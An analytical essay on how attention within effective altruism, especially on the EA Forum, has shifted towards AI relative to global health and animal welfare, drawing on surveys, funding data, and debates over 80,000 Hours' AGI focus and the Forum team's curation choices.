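Rethink Priorities regularly asks people in EA how much priority each cause should get, from no resources to "top priority". Respondents rate each cause separately and can give several the top rating. In the *EA Survey 2020*, global poverty had the highest average rating, significantly ahead of AI risk. But its rating had been falling since 2015, while those of AI risk and animal welfare had been rising. Members' stated priorities were therefore moving towards AI before the Forum's posts did. The averages could also have moved without anyone changing their mind, because people with different priorities joined or left.

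By 2024, AI risk had caught up with global health. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) had about 1,850 responses, with 35 percent of respondents rating AI risk a top priority and 30 percent rating global health one. About 70 percent rated each as a top or near-top priority. Animal welfare joined the leading causes for the first time, with 21 percent calling it a top priority.

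Arguments about the Forum rarely mention the causes that clearly lost ground in the survey. Ratings for climate change, mental health, nuclear security and research on how to choose between causes all fell after 2020, and climate change and mental health reached their lowest recorded levels in 2024. Only the ratings for AI risk and animal welfare had risen since 2022. There is little Forum data on these smaller causes, but "Climate change" was among the tags with the lowest average karma in 2023.

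People's priorities vary a lot with how involved they are in EA. Pedersen and Moss also asked what share of EA's resources should go to each broad group of causes. Highly engaged respondents gave 29.6 percent to helping people in the near term and 38.9 percent to longtermist causes, while less engaged respondents gave 45.8 and 29.7 percent. People who write on the Forum are presumably more engaged than average, so we should expect its posts to lean towards AI even if they reflect their writers' priorities perfectly.

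Even so, global health looks under-represented. Highly engaged respondents would give it and similar causes nearly 30 percent of resources, but estimates put these causes at 5 to 15 percent of posts. Laing guessed that 10 to 20 percent of the community put more of their money or time into global health than into anything else, and that this might be two to ten times its share of Forum content. If global health makes up 5 percent of posts, 10 to 20 percent is two to four times its share.

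### Where the money goes

Global health does much better with donors. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated for the charity Giving What We Can that about half the money moved by EA-style donors and evaluators in 2025 went to global health. About 30 percent went to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, up from about 20 percent in 2024. Moore calls these rough figures. The shares below come from Moore, from Pedersen and Moss, from JWS and, for the exact averages in the third row, from Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

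| | Global health | Animal welfare | AI or wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, end of 2023 | 14.7% | 13.9% | above 14.7% (AI safety) |
| Called a top priority, 2024 | 30% | 21% | 35% (AI risk) |
| Average preferred share of resources, 2024 | 36.6% (all near-term help for people) | 24.3% | 35.0% (longtermist causes) |
| All money moved, 2025 | about 50% | about 10% | about 30% (catastrophic risks) |
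| Coefficient Giving's money, 2025 | about 35% | about 10% | about 50% (catastrophic risks) |

The categories don't match exactly, but animal welfare received only about a tenth of the money, while members would give it about a quarter of resources. Its share of posts at the end of 2023 was close to that of global health.

Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, and its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. In the thread on Laing's post, Arepo had put global health at about 10 percent of one of Coefficient Giving's budgets, and another user replied that "global health and wellbeing" had received $400 million. That label covers more than health in poor countries. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished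 in 2025* (2026), also from Coefficient Giving, includes campaigns for farm animals and for housing reform in California. Moore's figure of 35 percent, or at least $350 million, is a better guide to funding for global health alone.

Corrected funding data show AI growing without a matching fall in global health, as do JWS's tag counts. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first concluded that AI had taken money from global health and that the squeeze was "really taking effect this year". Readers then pointed out that its estimate of GiveWell's grants for 2025 was about $155 million too low. The corrected figures showed that GiveWell's funding had held steady while total EA funding grew, and the author withdrew the conclusion.

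In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the allocation would rise from a planned $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell had granted $418 million from all sources in 2025. Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge and said the main reason was that it expected much more money for such programmes in future, much of it dependent on "extremely volatile assets". A secondary reason was that AI might make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid later, which favours spending sooner. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* takes the volatile assets to mean AI wealth, and argues that the budget for malaria nets now depends partly on the fortunes of AI companies.

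## Should AI have had so much room, and what did the Forum's managers do?

Some critics of the Forum wanted more discussion of AI there. In 2025 the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, proposed that maybe half of the movement's online debate should be about making the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. MacAskill didn't suggest that CEA enforce that share.

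He wanted EA to go beyond the usual AI safety topics and take up questions that few people worked on, such as whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, what character they should have, how a small group might use AI to seize power, and who should govern space. He wanted at least 30 percent of EA's teaching material to cover causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health. His figure for online debate was higher because he found these ideas "fresher and juicier", and because writing about AI already drew more interest.

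MacAskill argued that AI safety had fellowships to train people and salaries to attract them, while the newer subjects had almost nothing. He also thought EA had lost its intellectual energy. He called the Forum "pretty underwhelming" and said someone who wanted good replies to a blog post would do much better on LessWrong. He proposed pressing experienced people to post on the Forum, especially those already posting on LessWrong.

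Nick Laing objected that EA does not need a constant supply of new ideas to succeed, since what counts is the good people do. MacAskill answered that this would be right if EA had already found the best causes and they would stay the best, but he expected more change in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries. Another commenter said that serious EA writing had moved to magazines and academic journals, where it was edited and reached a wider public, and thought this was mostly a good thing. If that writing did move, a dull Forum is poor evidence that the movement itself is dull.

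The "juicier" argument is the weakest part of the proposal. One commenter warned that people in EA overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it, and that beginners could easily do harm in fields this young. *EA EDA* had made the related point in 2024 that a forum shifts towards whatever gets a response, which may have little to do with what helps the world.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, feared that people who built careers on these problems would grow attached to their own solutions and make a long pause in AI development harder to achieve. MacAskill replied that short delays bring most of the benefit. He thought stretching a period of rapid AI progress from six months to a year would be worth more than stretching it from one decade to two, and would be far easier.

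Wei Dai answered that several problems may all need solving. In his example, if the delay is measured in years, the chance of solving one problem is 50 percent with no delay, 75 percent after ten years and 88 percent after twenty, so the first decade helps twice as much as the second. But if success requires solving four such problems, the chance rises from 6 percent to 32 and then 59, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first. People would have plenty to write about AI under either view, but the two men disagreed about which AI posts the world needed.

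Yarrow Bouchard, a frequent critic of AI forecasts, rejected the premise and saw essentially no chance of AGI within seven years. Another commenter called this overconfident, noting that the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles for AI systems, had risen from under 10 percent to 29 percent during 2025. MacAskill himself thought there was a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass humans within ten years, and wanted the EA movement to be able to cope with that.

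### Does AI make other causes pointless?

Some people in EA go further than MacAskill and think AGI will soon make other work almost useless. Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined three arguments for this view. The first is that AI might solve problems such as malaria and factory farming if it does what people intend. The second is that AI might kill everyone if it doesn't, so the benefits of work on malaria wouldn't last long. The third is that AI might change the world so much that any plan made now will be obsolete, so it would be better to save resources and wait.

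The researchers replied that problems often persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. AI might design cheap cultured meat, but someone would still have to build the factories, change the law and persuade people to eat it, and meat companies would have AI too. An AI that follows most people's present wishes might make factory farming cheaper and larger. Even if AI did solve a problem in five years, reducing the harm until then would be worthwhile. The researchers added that the same arguments also count against work on AI, because an AI able to solve everything could also solve AI safety, and a future too unpredictable for malaria plans is too unpredictable for many AI plans.

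A commenter granted most of this but said it missed the strongest case for AI, which is that AI matters more. A bed net can save as many lives as before and still be a worse use of money than AI safety. One of the researchers answered that they had deliberately chosen a narrower question. The researcher also doubted that AI always matters more, because AI may make some other work more valuable. For example, if the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is knowledge, and AI supplies it, then controlling the ingredients becomes much more useful.

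A third participant suggested a milder claim, that AI cuts the value of other work by perhaps 50 to 90 percent. The researcher agreed that "AI might solve this" can greatly reduce a project's expected value but didn't want to apply one discount to everything. This seems right, so the argument gives people good reason to keep writing about malaria and hen welfare, but someone who accepts all of it could still want most of the front page to be about AI.

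### The case for variety

JWS, whose tag counts showed AI's rise, accepted in *EA EDA* that AI safety could be important but was suspicious of the idea that one cause should be overwhelmingly the most important. JWS also called the turn towards AI safety risky for EA's future. In June 2024, after a large EA conference in London, JWS returned to the subject in *JWS's Quick takes* (2023), a running thread of short comments. JWS wrote that AI safety was clearly no longer neglected within EA and that the case for its overwhelming importance had received too little scrutiny.

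Ben Millwood replied that a crowded conference can't show that AI alignment is no longer neglected, because if alignment deserves as much attention as climate change, even a conference entirely about AI would leave it neglected. Chris Leong added that the world as a whole was neglecting AI governance in particular. JWS conceded the point about neglect and restated the worry, saying that AI safety was "too large a part of EA".

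David Mathers put the risk of human extinction from AI below 0.1 percent, but he argued that anyone who really believes it is 1 percent should side with the people sounding the alarm, because a 1 percent risk to eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. That supports a lot of work on AI, but it doesn't show that one discussion site should host most of the debate about it, and JWS's complaint was partly about how EA talks to people outside it.

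The newcomer who had counted the AI threads on the front page had come from an introductory workshop. They had trained in cosmology, now worked on cultural loss, and thought AI risk was a fad. They had assumed that EA's leaders were using the excitement about AI to steer people towards more pressing problems. Someone explained that most of those leaders had long considered AI the top cause, which worried the newcomer more. Others suggested hiding the topic, reading the posts tagged as sceptical of AI risk, or working on poverty and ignoring the AI discussion.

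One commenter could see why someone who had just heard about a range of causes might arrive at the Forum and wonder if it was the Alignment Forum. "It might even feel a bit like bait and switch?" the commenter wrote, and suggested checking whether newcomers left after meeting a "wall of AI". Another was sure that nobody intended a trick, and blamed funders' priorities. But a newcomer can still feel misled even if nobody planned the front page that way. A count of how many newcomers leave would help, but nobody in the thread had one.

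### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

The career advice group 80,000 Hours had also faced the charge of bait and switch in March 2025, when it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its new effort into helping AGI go well. It thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that there was still time to influence the laws and norms around it. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the shift changed how it used its staff's time more than it changed its opinion.

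The group kept its old articles online and its general career guide in print, but planned no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It would do "little to no investigation" of careers in other causes and would do less to build the EA community. It acknowledged that the other causes would become more neglected, and called the decision a bet that might not pay off.

*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced the change on the Forum, and some of the most popular replies came from people who took AI seriously but still regretted the decision. A user called Rockwell thought the new direction was valuable but wanted it under a new name, because no small project could soon replace a trusted career service for all causes. zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, thought that central organisations should not commit entirely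 to one cause. In a survey, about 30 percent of people in EA had said they would not have joined if the movement hadn't focused on their own top cause.

Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours said the group had considered a separate AI site and might still build one. But its existing website did not convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. Chana Messinger, a newer colleague, wanted EA organisations to act on their beliefs, and admitted that the move might harm the community that had produced them.

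University organisers had a more immediate problem. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the EA group at the University of Chicago, expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. Laing thought it would now be "a bit of a bait and switch" to send someone there for open-ended advice when all the advice led to AI. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, saw the change as an improvement because it was better for advisers with strong views to say so than to appear open. A user called Jason answered that candour was only part of the issue, since advisers can hold strong views and still help clients pursue other goals, as therapists do.

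The user untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to name in advance the conditions under which it would reverse its shift toward AI, such as investment in AI falling below a set amount or models failing a given test by 2030. The group had said it would look for signs that it had gone wrong, but it hadn't listed any.

Oscar Howie, chief of staff to CEA's head, replied for CEA, which owns the Forum. He said CEA would stay "principles-first", meaning it would promote EA's way of choosing between problems rather than any single answer. He supported 80,000 Hours' right to reach its own answer, and said CEA might fill some of the gaps. MacAskill later worried that the "principles-first" slogan could become an excuse for keeping the same old causes, and had the impression that EA's communications staff wanted to play AI down. In the thread on Laing's post, Arepo complained that CEA was leaning increasingly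 towards AI.

### What CEA did

CEA doesn't appear to have ever set a target for AI's share of the Forum, or a default boost or penalty for AI posts. The default weights it announced were for "Community" posts. LessWrong's managers were more willing to intervene. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* reports that in 2022, faced with a "deluge of AI content", they planned either to penalize AI posts or to rank posts on rationality and on how the world works as if they had more karma. LessWrong later promoted those two categories.

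The Forum team did shape the site's content in other ways. Sarah Cheng, who took over the project in August 2024, published a new strategy in January 2025. Cheng thought the team had focused too much on software and too little on the community. Under the new strategy, staff would spend more time running events and finding and encouraging good writers. Cheng wanted experts in different fields to work together on the site, and wondered how far the team could rely on "the natural inclinations of the community" to maintain expertise across EA's subjects. The strategy did not specify a balance between causes. The team was too small to follow them all, and considered asking volunteers to oversee some.

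During 2025, CEA cut the staff working on the Forum from the equivalent of about five full-time people to about two, while Cheng's wider team pursued CEA's goal of growth through a newsletter, a list of job opportunities and a new introductory website. In *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, Cheng (2025) counted 2.5 full-time equivalents, costing about $600,000 a year. Whatever the team thought about the balance of causes, it had only three-quarters of one position for content work, such as finding writers and planning events.

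Vasco Grilo thought that even this was too much. He divided the Forum's daily cost by its roughly 240 daily hours of use and got about $6.17 an hour, which he doubted many users would pay. Will Aldred replied that the cost should be compared with the good that users go on to do. He guessed that his own work over four years had been worth at least $1 million, that the Forum had added 20 percent to it, and that he had spent 500 hours reading the site. That works out to a benefit of $400 an hour. The first of these guesses is generous, but Aldred was right that what people would pay to read the Forum is a poor measure of how much their reading helps others.

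### Debate weeks

Debate weeks were the most visible way the Forum's managers influenced what users discussed. The team puts a statement on a banner at the top of the front page, logged-in users mark how far they agree on a sliding scale, and invited writers contribute posts. The Forum had already held a debate on pausing AI development in 2023. *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) lists the three that followed, and *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (Tremlett, 2026) announces the next.

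| Date | What users debated |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Whether to pause AI development |
| July 2024 | Whether the welfare of AI systems should be an EA priority |
| October 2024 | Whether an extra $100 million would do more for animal welfare than for global health |
| March 2025 | Whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which we survive |
| March 2026 | Whether AGI that goes well for humans would probably go well for animals |

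Three of the five debates were directly about AI, and only the October 2024 debate had global health in its question. Users also had some say in the subjects. They won the right to choose the 2026 topic by giving $15,000 to a shared donation fund. One user proposed "EA focuses too much on AI", which got 12 karma. The philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion, that EA gives too little weight to the chance of AGI arriving late, got 36. A version of the eventual topic began as a comment by the user Kevin Xia, which Tremlett entered in the contest. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (2026), Tremlett asked readers to help with the wording.

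Tremlett looked for statements that would split readers and on which few had a ready opinion. The debate over animals versus global health had nearly failed that test because so many people agreed. These criteria favour new questions, and in 2026 more of those were about AI. CEA's content policies also limited the choice. A proposal that resisting the decline of democracy was now more urgent than traditional longtermist concerns had also received 36 karma, but it conflicted with those policies. Laing complained that the Forum had been about to have a great discussion and wasn't allowed to.

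### Laing's proposals for global health

Laing wanted global health workers, especially those starting charities, to make a point of using the Forum, and the people who remained to write and reply more. He also wanted moderators to keep some balance in the posts they highlighted and the debates they ran, but he didn't ask the team to limit AI content. He thought it would not be a disaster if global health faded from the site, but he saw two downsides. Fewer people would publicly examine where EA's global health money went. And with 80,000 Hours focused on other areas, a Forum with little about helping people now would make EA harder for some newcomers to understand. That could eventually lead to fewer people working on animals and AI as well.

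Oscar D, the reader who works on AI governance, did not want the Forum team to show favouritism, though he thought the fall in curated global health posts might need correcting. Laing changed the wording of his proposal in response. The objection is reasonable, since supporters of other causes will complain if the team promotes one. But the team already favours some causes when it chooses which posts to curate and which subjects to debate, even if it doesn't consider causes when choosing. Under a modest version of Laing's proposal, curators would check whether they were overlooking good posts on less fashionable subjects.

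Tremlett said that he would be sad to see the conversation end, and asked for ideas for events and for writers whose work the Forum could repost. He had replied similarly to MacAskill some months earlier, asking how the Forum could encourage more discussion of governance after AGI. Mo Putera suggested a poll every two weeks on a current dispute in global health, and more reposts from global health newsletters. Tremlett also promised a week-long event related to global health in April 2026. His posts from that month include a discussion of *Better Futures*, a series of essays that MacAskill had cited in his proposal, but no global health event, though a colleague may have run it.

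By then the team had stopped pursuing growth on the Forum, and its staff had shrunk to a little over 1.5 full-time equivalents. Cheng and Tremlett wanted a steadier supply of good writing from a small group of strong contributors, and Cheng was willing to accept fewer users for a healthier site. Cheng found that disputes about the movement produced the worst comments, and no longer trusted the community to correct itself. In 2026 Cheng left CEA to become an engineer at 80,000 Hours and handed the Forum to Tremlett, who had not yet announced its new direction.
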